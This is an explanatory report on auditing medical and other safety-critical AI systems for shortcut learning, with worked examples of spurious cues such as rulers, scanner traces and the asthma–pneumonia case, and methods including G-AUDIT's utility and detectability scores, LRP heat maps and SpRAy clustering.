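# Auditing AI systems in safety-critical use for shortcut learning

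## What a shortcut is and why good test scores can hide one

Most AI systems that read medical images, inspect manufactured parts or estimate a patient's risk learn their rule from examples. The developer collects past cases with known answers, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers, without anyone writing down the rule. The developer then scores the model on cases kept out of training, and a good score on this held-out test is the usual evidence that the model works.

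But there is often more than one way to get the right answer on training cases, and some of those ways have little to do with the problem. If doctors mostly lay a ruler beside the skin lesions that worry them, the ruler predicts cancer in the photographs, and a model can score well by detecting rulers. It will fail on a patient whose lesion was photographed without one. An audit is a planned and documented search for such shortcuts in a named system that ends in a decision. Most of the evidence on what an audit can find comes from medicine.

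### Cues, shortcuts and confounders

A cue is any feature of the input that a model can use to reach its answer, whether or not it should. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the development data but is not a valid basis for the decision and may stop predicting it elsewhere. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

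Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts more formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. F_input is the set of all input features, and F_relevant is the subset that solves the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any input feature outside F_relevant is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. F_relevant cannot be determined from the data alone, so someone has to specify the intended way to solve the task, which is the hard part.

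A confounder is a factor linked to both the input and the answer, and it can create a shortcut. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives the simplest medical case: two sites see different mixes of disease and own different makes of scanner, so the site ties the scanner to the diagnosis although neither causes the other. (Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut itself. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this.)

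Relying on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst looked for a cue instead, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907). He used large blinders to block the horse's view of the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could also give the cue on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

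Earlier trials with smaller blinders had misled several observers. In 39 of 108 such tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Anyone who counted those as blind tests would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signal. Similarly, a system that depends on a cue can pass a check that only partly removes it.

### One marker, two hospitals

Suppose a developer has 1,000 images, 500 of sick patients and 500 of healthy ones. A small marker appears on 450 of the sick patients' images and on 50 of the healthy ones'. A rule that labels a patient sick if the marker is present, and healthy otherwise, is right for 900 of the 1,000 images without using any medical information.

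Medical papers often report three measures, and the rule does well on all of them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, also 90% here. AUC (some papers write AUROC) is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the rule ranks 81% correctly and 1% wrongly, and ties 18%, which gives an AUC of 0.90.

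Now move the system to a hospital that puts the marker on half of each group.

| | Sick with marker | Healthy with marker | Right answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| New hospital | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The system now misses 250 sick patients where it used to miss 50, and it would do as well by tossing a coin.

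A held-out test will not reveal this. If the developer sets aside 200 of the original images at random, about 90 of the 100 from sick patients will carry the marker, as will about 10 of the 100 from healthy patients, so the rule will be right about 180 times in 200, or 90% of the time. Testing on ten times as many images from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of that 90%. Worse, the test can lead a developer to choose the shortcut. A model that detected the disease itself and was right 85% of the time at either hospital would score lower on images from the original hospital.

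Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example from pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small neural network easily learned to sort new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to sort by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position and number of white pixels), and they point out that no test on data of the same kind can tell these rules apart. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) make the same criticism of standard practice in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, because a random split puts the same biases in both the training set and the test set.

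On medical images, a shortcut can raise a model's score on a familiar test while greatly lowering its score when the pattern is reversed. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, added an artefact such as a small tag to a growing share of the training images that showed disease. They then tested each model on images with the same pattern and on images where the artefact appeared on the healthy cases instead. On chest X-rays, a tighter link in training raised the AUC on the first test and lowered it on the second. On CT scans with the tag, the AUC of models first trained on everyday photographs dropped from 0.84 to 0.02 on the reversed test, which means that they ranked almost every pair of diseased and healthy images the wrong way round. The AUC of models first trained on medical images dropped to 0.22. The experiment was deliberately harsh, with small training sets and a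 complete reversal that few hospitals would ever produce, so the figures do not predict losses in practice.

A model may use the marker even when the disease is also visible in the image, because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn, and that a clean shortcut can predict the label better than a noisy medical sign. A printed letter, for example, varies much less from image to image than an early tumour does.

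### Where shortcuts come from

Juodelyte and colleagues separate shortcuts that belong to the patient from those that belong to the surroundings, while *ShortKit-ML* (2026) groups clinical shortcuts into acquisition artefacts, scanner or institution identity, and stand-ins for demographic groups. For an audit, it helps to ask how the cue became linked with the answer, since that suggests who might know about it. Most published cases fall under four origins, which overlap slightly: artefacts in the file, the site or device, the process of care, and the patient group.

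Artefacts in the image file are the easiest shortcut cues to picture. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists text markers and left-or-right labels in two large American X-ray collections. Everyday photographs also contain artefacts. According to a TU Berlin press release, *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), one classifier that had won international competitions recognised some of its images by a copyright watermark. People can usually see this kind of cue if they know to look for it.

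Sites and devices leave traces that are often much fainter. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospital systems almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied X-rays from a Spanish hospital where two makes of scanner had each supplied about half the images. By their count, roughly nine in ten of the images with a collapsed lung came from one make. A shortcut can arise even with a single machine, because its sensors wear and its software changes. If a study enrols its sick patients first and its healthy ones later, the machine's age can predict the diagnosis, a risk that *Photoacoustic device fingerprints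 induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) raises for scanners that combine light and ultrasound.

Medical staff create a cue whenever they respond to an illness before the data reach the model. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest drain, and the drain shows on the X-ray. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. The second figure matters more for a patient whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet. In their own experiment with a newer model, the gap was only 0.028, though some of their drain labels were wrong. Shortcuts also occur in industry. Steinmann and colleagues mention a model for sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from production speed when it should have used the forces applied to the metal.

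The last source of shortcuts is the patient group. Sex, age and race can all predict a diagnosis in a given dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted race from several types of medical image although human experts could see no sign of it. Inspection by eye is therefore a weak safeguard here. A recorded attribute may also stand in for something else, as ethnicity can for skin colour in close-up photographs of the skin. Juodelyte and colleagues argue that a developer who finds the real cause can choose a more targeted remedy.

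### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case from the process of care, which involves no images, comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one in which a history of asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

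Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the model was meant to help decide which patients needed a hospital bed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract on the same project, notes that asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A model that rated them as low-risk could have led hospitals to withhold the care that was keeping them alive.

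Neural networks were the most accurate models tested, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. The team still rejected the networks. They knew how to repair the asthma problem, but they worried about patterns they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

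Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features per patient. The model showed each feature's contribution as a separate graph, which an expert could delete or redraw. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the methods they compared, yet asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause. Nothing in the test score would have prompted an expert to change these graphs, because the 4,352 test patients had received the same kind of care as the rest.

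This shortcut is in one respect harder to detect than the marker. Another hospital that also rushed asthmatics to intensive care would show the same pattern, so the model might well pass a test on that hospital's patients.

### When context is legitimate

An auditor cannot define shortcuts by a formula and let software find them, because useful context and shortcuts look alike in the data. In the pneumonia model, for example, a patient's age raises the predicted risk for the very old, as doctors would expect. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting birds into land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to judge by the bird's body, but it is evidence if the task is to judge by habitat. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that people use context too, and calls a cue "harmful" only if it can trigger the answer when the object is absent from the image.

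*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines how 287 research papers define a spurious correlation. Only 12 of them, or 4%, used a causal definition. The others used one or more of four criteria: whether the correlation holds on new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a human would use (18%). A causal definition would not settle which correlations are spurious either. The moon affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so a model might predict tides fairly well from moonlight even though moonlight does not cause them.

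These standards can disagree about the same cue. Asthma is relevant to a lung infection, and its link with survival may hold in new hospitals, so it could pass the two most popular standards. It fails because acting on it would hurt people. A statistician can't discover that from the data alone, because it depends on how hospitals treat asthma and what the model's output will be used to decide. The judgement needs a clinician, or an engineer in a factory. It must also be made for a stated use, because a chest drain is a fair cue for a program that retrieves records of past treatment but a bad one for a program that looks for untreated collapsed lungs.

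### How common, and when to look

It is much harder to say how many working systems rely on shortcuts than to explain how a shortcut arises. The figure readers are most likely to come across is from Klaus-Robert Müller, a professor of machine learning at TU Berlin, who said in the 2019 press release that it was "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. This was a conjecture, not an estimate based on a sample of deployed systems. The study that the release announced had examined image classifiers and programs that play Atari games. Müller also called for a systematic examination, which does not depend on his number and, if anything, is supported by the lack of a better one.

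A system can be reviewed at three points. The first is before market approval, when a public regulator decides whether the developer may sell it. This is the best time to look for cues in the training data and the model, because the developer has both. But neither the developer nor the regulator can know the practices of every future customer. In the marker example, the developer's files would contain no record that another hospital marks half its patients.

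The second moment is before deployment, when an operator, such as a hospital or a company that runs a fleet of vehicles, can test the system on its own cases, although it may not have access to the training data. Testing on a few hundred local images with reliable diagnoses would quickly reveal the marker rule.

The third is during use, when sensors age, suppliers update software, and staff change their routines, so a cue that was harmless at the start can stop working. The system can also change the outcomes it predicts. If a hospital sent fewer asthmatic patients to intensive care because a model had rated them as low-risk, the death rate among those patients would rise, and only someone still comparing predictions with outcomes would notice.

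## Checking the data for cues a model could exploit

Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model, because a shortcut usually starts as a pattern in the training data. They need the inputs, the correct answers (labels) and a record of each case's attributes, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the make of camera. An attribute is a possible shortcut if it predicts the label and a model can detect it from the input.

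### Predicting the diagnosis without the image

The easiest check is to train a small model to predict the label from the images' metadata alone, such as file dimensions, dates and identifiers, and score it on held-out cases. Some metadata are relevant to a diagnosis, as age is for skin cancer. But if fields with no medical meaning predict the label much better than guessing, something about how people assembled the dataset has linked those fields to the label.

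*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports this check on a public collection of brain MRI scans. On the main task, separating scans with a tumour from scans without one, the file headers alone gave a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959, where guessing would score 0.5. On the harder task of telling apart healthy scans and three kinds of tumour, the headers scored 0.652, against 0.25 for guessing. The healthy scans had come from one source and the tumour scans from others, so the file format revealed the source and therefore the diagnosis.

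*Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examined six mammography datasets, and three failed at least one of the controls it treats as grounds for stopping. In the Chinese Mammography Database, the prefix of the patient's ID, which marks a sub-collection, predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.78.

A metadata cue does harm only if it reaches the model, and some cues reach it directly. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, lists filenames passed to the model with the image, diagnoses printed in the image, source watermarks, and scanner overlays that show the protocol or the patient's position. It usually recommends removing the cue, but if a doctor needs an overlay to interpret the image safely, it recommends keeping the overlay and documenting it.

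An image model normally never sees a patient's ID. But if the patients in one sub-collection were scanned on a different machine, the pixels may carry the same information as the ID, and the metadata check can't show whether they do.

### Rulers and dark frames

It also cannot find a cue that nobody recorded. Skin datasets rarely record whether a photograph contains a ruler, so someone has to inspect the images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, labelled 2,000 skin images by hand and combined them with earlier labels, for a total of 2,001 benign and 2,000 malignant lesions. Dark frames, the black corners or borders that some instruments leave around a picture, were about five times as common in the malignant images (26.1%) as in the benign ones (5.2%). Rulers were only 1.39 times as common in the malignant images (29.3%,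 compared with 21.1%).

The same paper cites earlier work that linked rulers to benign lesions, but in its own counts rulers tend to appear with malignant ones. The direction may depend on which clinics supplied the images, since a doctor may use a ruler to measure a suspicious lesion or to track a harmless mole. Either way, an auditor cannot assume that a link found in one dataset holds in another.

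Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven kinds of artefact in 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and skin patches. None correlated strongly with malignancy, but neural networks could detect all seven easily. On images from the larger of the study's two datasets, the ruler detector reached an AUC of 0.98, and even the worst detector, for gel bubbles, reached 0.85. Counting artefacts is therefore not enough, and an audit has to measure both how easily a model can detect each one and how strongly it correlates with the diagnosis.

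### Utility

G-AUDIT, a method from scientists at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, measures both. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), and the journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). Other tools also check training data, such as AEquity, which Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* presents.

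G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores, utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the label before learning the attribute. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning it. For a yes-or-no label whose probability of "yes" is p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

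Take 500 malignant and 500 benign images, with a ruler in 200 of the malignant ones and 50 of the benign ones.

| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Ruler | 200 | 50 | 80% | 0.722 bits |
| No ruler | 300 | 450 | 40% | 0.971 bits |

A quarter of the images have a ruler, so H(Y|A) is 0.25 × 0.722 + 0.75 × 0.971, or about 0.909 bits. The ruler's utility is 1 − 0.909, or about 0.091 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for the marker at the first hospital in the two-hospital example. The hand counts by Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues give utilities of roughly 0.064 bits for frames and 0.006 bits for rulers, so frames were about ten times as informative.

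These raw figures are not comparable with the preprint's utility scores, which are adjusted for the entropy of the variables and for chance. The second adjustment matters because an attribute with many values can look informative by chance. In the extreme case, an ID number unique to each patient leaves no uncertainty about the labels in the dataset, but it does not help predict the label of a new patient.

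### Detectability

Computing utility requires only a table of attributes and labels. Detectability also requires the inputs, because it concerns whether a model could infer the attribute from them. G-AUDIT tests this by training a model to predict the attribute. For skin images, a modest neural network receives the image and predicts an attribute such as the year it was taken. The detectability score is the mutual information between the true values A and the predictions Â, again adjusted for chance.

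A network can memorise its training images, so the auditor has to score it on others. G-AUDIT uses cross-validation because a single test set would leave most of the dataset unexamined. It divides the data into K parts, trains a network on all but one, predicts the attribute for the part left out, and repeats this for each part. With K = 3 and 1,000 images, this takes three training runs on about 667 images each, and every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

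A network can score above chance as a ruler detector without being able to detect rulers, if it can recognise a lesion type that often appears with them. In the example above, 80% of the images with a ruler are malignant, against 40% of those without one. A network that recognises malignant lesions perfectly but cannot detect rulers would reach an AUC of 0.70 by guessing "ruler" for every malignant lesion.

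*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, demonstrated the problem using a non-existent artefact. The team left a set of skin images unchanged and gave them made-up "artefact" labels that correlated with malignancy. Where the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted these labels well above chance. When the team controlled for the diagnosis, the artefact no longer appeared detectable.

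G-AUDIT controls for the diagnosis, which statisticians call conditioning on the label, by training one set of networks on malignant images and another on benign ones. The diagnosis never varies within either group, so it can't help a network guess whether an image contains a ruler.

Conditioning on the label is only right if the label affects the input, as a melanoma affects how its photograph looks (Y → X). In other tasks, the input affects the label. A patient's condition on the first day in intensive care helps to determine whether the patient lives (X → Y), and there conditioning can create a false association. Drenkow and colleagues use the example of trauma wounds and disease. In an extreme case, the two are unrelated, and patients die if they have either one and survive otherwise. Among the patients who died, everyone without wounds must have had the disease, so wounds predict a lower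 chance of disease, although they don't among patients in general. For these tasks, G-AUDIT trains on all the cases together. An auditor who isn't sure of the direction can compute the score both ways.

Controlling for the diagnosis apparently does little to stop the method from finding faint cues. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to skin images at decreasing strengths, including some far too low for people to see. The test still found noise so weak that a network detected it with an AUC of only 0.71. It stopped finding the noise at a tenth of that strength, when the network was close to guessing.

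The researchers also tried 36 combinations of artificial artefact and correlation strength. The test identified 32 as visible, and the four it missed all involved light image compression that barely affected the diagnostic models. Among artefacts of equal utility, those that were easier to detect generally caused larger losses when the correlation was reversed. This is good evidence that the two scores track risk, although the researchers had inserted these artefacts themselves.

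### Turning the scores into a possible loss

A utility of 0.05 is hard for a hospital to interpret. To make it easier to understand, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial shortcut that any model can detect: a watermark in a fixed place on an image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.

At first the watermark matches the label exactly. The auditor flips it on a random share of the cases, which lowers its utility. Flipping 100 cases in 1,000, for example, leaves a watermark that agrees with the label 90% of the time, much like the marker at the first hospital. At each level of utility, the auditor trains a diagnostic model and tests it twice, once on cases with the same pattern and once on cases where the watermark always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC is the worst-case loss for that level. The auditor then looks up the utility of a real attribute, such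 as image height, and finds the loss at that level.

The preprint calls the result an approximate upper bound. It is pessimistic because it assumes that the model can detect the real attribute perfectly and that the link reverses completely in use. However, it covers only one shortcut at a time, so a model that combines several could exceed the bound.

### Cameras, clinics and missing measurements

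The preprint applies G-AUDIT to three medical datasets. The largest image set is ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions. Drenkow and colleagues sorted the lesions into malignant and benign and excluded images with missing attribute values.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
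| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width stand out on both scores. In the watermark test, cues at that level of utility lowered AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to 0.70.

Image height can reveal which clinic took a picture. Suppose 40% of the lesions photographed at a clinic for high-risk patients are malignant, and its camera saves pictures 1,000 pixels high. At a general practice, 10% are malignant, and the camera saves pictures 600 pixels high. The height of a picture then identifies the clinic, and therefore whether the chance of cancer is 40% or 10%. The clinic is a confounder here, and *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes the same mechanism for hospitals in general. The preprint suggests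 that height, width and year are proxies for camera or clinic, although it does not list image sizes by clinic.

Cropping and resizing do not solve this. The audit resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to the networks, which removed the original height, but the height's detectability was still 0.887. Something correlated with height must have survived the resizing, perhaps sharpness, colour or framing.

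ICT&health describes a real case of two clinics that used different cameras. One treated mainly high-risk patients, and the other ran a general dermatology practice. One clinic also regularly put rulers in its photographs to track the growth of lesions. A model trained on the combined photographs could learn to judge by the camera or the ruler, and neither would be present in a photograph a patient took with a smartphone.

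The earlier audit by Pavlak and colleagues covered HAM10000, a set of skin images from two sites. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and surgical ink. Skin colour, though, had a utility of zero in ISIC 2019. An audit result applies only to the dataset and task audited. A utility of zero also doesn't show that a model will work equally well on all skin colours, because showing that requires separate results for each group.

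The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, for example by casting doubt on what they say. Drenkow and colleagues compared the patient's race and sex with the clinical specialty. Specialty had the highest utility for two of the three kinds of language, those concerning compliance with treatment and the patient's appearance or demeanour. An audit confined to legally protected characteristics would have missed specialty. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

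In this task, it was unclear whether the label shapes the text or the text shapes the label, so the team calculated detectability both ways. The results were similar.

The third dataset, used to predict which patients would die, had 34,386 records from an American intensive-care database, each with 40 features from the patient's first day. Some of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for instance, was recorded as a negative number, which any model can detect. Treatments such as ventilation and drugs to raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. For some attributes, the worst-case drop in AUC again reached 0.2.

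It is harder to say whether these are shortcuts. A patient on a ventilator is usually very ill, but staff decide whom to ventilate and what to measure, and another hospital may decide differently, as in the asthma example. G-AUDIT can flag "temperature missing" as a possible shortcut, but a clinician has to judge whether the model should be allowed to use it.

### Where a dataset audit falls short

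G-AUDIT can only test attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 audit did not cover rulers because they were not among its attributes. Pavlak and colleagues could include them for HAM10000 because they had extra metadata from *Skin Deep Unlearning*, for which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) had labelled rulers entirely by hand. For surgical markings, a program first searched for certain colours, but people still had to check the results. A developer with a million images would have to label a sample, or train a detector and accept some errors.

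Labelling more artefacts may not be enough. Bissoto and colleagues found that seven hand-labelled artefacts did not explain why skin-lesion models still did far better than chance with the lesion covered up. They thought that many weak cues might add up, but considered it more likely that the models were detecting subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. Checking image height helps a little, because it can reveal a difference between cameras even if nobody recorded which camera was used. But the audit will miss any cue that is not associated with an attribute in the file.

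A high detectability score shows that a model could use an attribute, but a particular model may not. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) first showed that networks could predict some of the metadata from fetal and cervix images, then tested separately whether a classifier used the same features to make its diagnosis. In the intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues found that the more detectable an attribute was, the easier it was to recover from a trained model's internal representation, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 for six types of attribute predictor. This supports the detectability score, but a model can hold information without acting on it. Finding out whether a finished product reacts to a ruler requires testing the product itself, as dermatologists have done with marketed skin-cancer software.

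The method also has little track record outside medicine. According to ICT&health, the researchers expect it to work in other sectors eventually, but the preprint includes no tests on data from driving, aviation or industrial inspection.

The biggest practical obstacle is getting access to the data. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review of software that looks for small growths in the lungs, notes that the training data behind most commercial algorithms are not public. A hospital that buys such a product can't audit the data, so the audit has to be done by the developer or by a regulator with the power to demand the data. Auditing need not be a heavy burden, because one audit covers every model trained on the same data for the same task. For a new task, the auditor can reuse the attribute predictions and only has to recalculate the scores.

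An operator can still use the method on its own test cases, and probably should. If nearly all the malignant lesions in a hospital's test set came from one camera, a system that had learned to recognise that camera would pass the test.

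## Inspecting what a trained model relies on

An audit of the data can show that rulers predict cancer in a set of photographs, but an auditor has to examine the model to find out whether it has learned to use them. One approach is to calculate how much each part of an input contributed to the output and display the result as a heat map. Another is to search the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs internally, for traces of a cue.

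### How a heat map divides up the output

A heat map gives each pixel of an image a score and colours the image accordingly. There are many ways to calculate the scores. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), they add up to the model's output:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, such as its score for "pneumonia", and R_p is the part of that output that LRP assigns to pixel p.

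LRP works backwards through the model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which combines signals from the layer before it. LRP divides the output among the neurons of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. If neuron i contributed z_ij to neuron j, it receives

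R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_ij / Σ_k z_kj

where k runs over all the neurons that fed neuron j.

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 10 for pneumonia, with 6 points coming from neuron A and 4 from neuron B. Neuron A receives 3 units of signal from a printed marker and 1 from the lung, so its 6 points split into 4.5 for the marker and 1.5 for the lung. Neuron B receives 1 unit from the marker and 3 from the lung, so its 4 points split into 1 for the marker and 3 for the lung. In total, the marker gets 5.5 points and the lung gets 4.5.

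Many other divisions would add up to 10, so the sum rule doesn't prove that LRP has divided the score correctly. A better test is to change the highlighted part of the image and see whether the output changes.

### The horse and the source tag

The best-known result from this method comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the study behind the TU Berlin press release. The study compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored well on the test set.

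On pictures of horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag. When the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" dropped sharply, but the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

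Examining heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes them quicker to compare.
3. Group similar maps, using a technique called spectral clustering.
4. Check the clustering's eigenvalues, a series of numbers that describe how the maps group together. A large jump from one to the next indicates well-separated clusters, which a person then inspects.

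For the older model, SpRAy found four ways of recognising a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. SpRAy can't determine which of these are acceptable. Hurdles, for instance, might be fair evidence for a program that sorts sports photographs.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network only accepted square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane pictures mostly had plain blue sky at their edges, which gave the padding a distinctive look, and the network had learned to use this to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the shortcut. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

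### When the cue moves around

SpRAy compares heat maps by position, so it works best on cues that always appear in the same place, such as a source tag, and less well on cues such as a ruler, which can lie anywhere in a photograph.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, demonstrated the problem with a melanoma classifier trained on ISIC 2019, the skin image collection that G-AUDIT also covered. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images. Clustering the heat maps revealed the circle, but the images with rulers did not form a cluster.

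The team then clustered the images by relevance scores from inside the network, which LRP computes on its way back to the image, instead of by scores for pixels. For each feature the network had learned to detect, they kept only the highest score anywhere in the image. This time the ruler images formed a cluster. Clustering the network's neurons instead of the images also revealed groups that responded to rulers, hair and a bluish tint.

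No single method found every artefact. When the researchers brightened the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, clustering the neurons did not clearly reveal the change, but clustering the images did. An artificial timestamp on images of the digestive tract was hard to find because the model relied on it so heavily that it did not stand out as unusual. Searching for odd clusters can miss a shortcut that has become the model's normal strategy, so a method that also describes typical strategies can help. Together, the methods detected all the artefacts in the study, but the researchers had chosen or inserted these themselves and knew what to look for.

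Pahde and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the hand labelling that limits a data audit. The auditor starts with a few images from a suspicious cluster and trains a simple classifier to separate their internal activations from those of other images. This gives a direction, h, in the space of activations. Every other image x then receives a score

s = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the list of its activations. A high score means that the image probably contains the artefact. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and retrains the classifier. In skin images and chest X-rays, this turned up rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

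Some cues have no clear outline, such as a patient's sex, which affects much of a chest X-ray. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, looked for such cues by comparing three models. In their chest X-ray experiment, the model under audit learned to detect fluid around the lungs from skewed data, in which 4,500 women and 500 men had the condition and 500 women and 4,500 men did not. A reference model learned the same task from balanced data, and a third model learned to predict the patient's sex.

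For each test image, the team made a heat map from each model, divided it into a grid and ranked the squares. They then measured how closely the audited model's ranking matched the sex model's, after removing the similarity accounted for by the reference model's ranking. The remaining similarity, which suggests reliance on sex, was concentrated around the breast shadow and in lower areas outside the lungs, whereas the evidence shared with the reference model was mostly in the lungs. For one type of network, the audited model's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst of the four groups (men and women with and without the condition), compared with 12 points for the reference model.

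Achara and colleagues also sorted the images into eight recurring patterns, because a single average map can hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to select the riskiest fifth of the other half. Across five datasets, this fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. The evidence on whether the maps found the right regions is mixed. Masking the apparent shortcut regions narrowed the gap between groups on chest X-rays but widened it on slides of lymph-node tissue. The method also requires the auditor to name the attribute in advance and to have enough balanced data to train two more models.

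### Shortcuts in foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Developers usually train it without task-specific labels, for instance by having it match pictures to captions. A hospital or company can then train a small classifier to turn the model's embeddings into diagnoses. If the embeddings emphasise a shortcut, every classifier built on them may inherit it.

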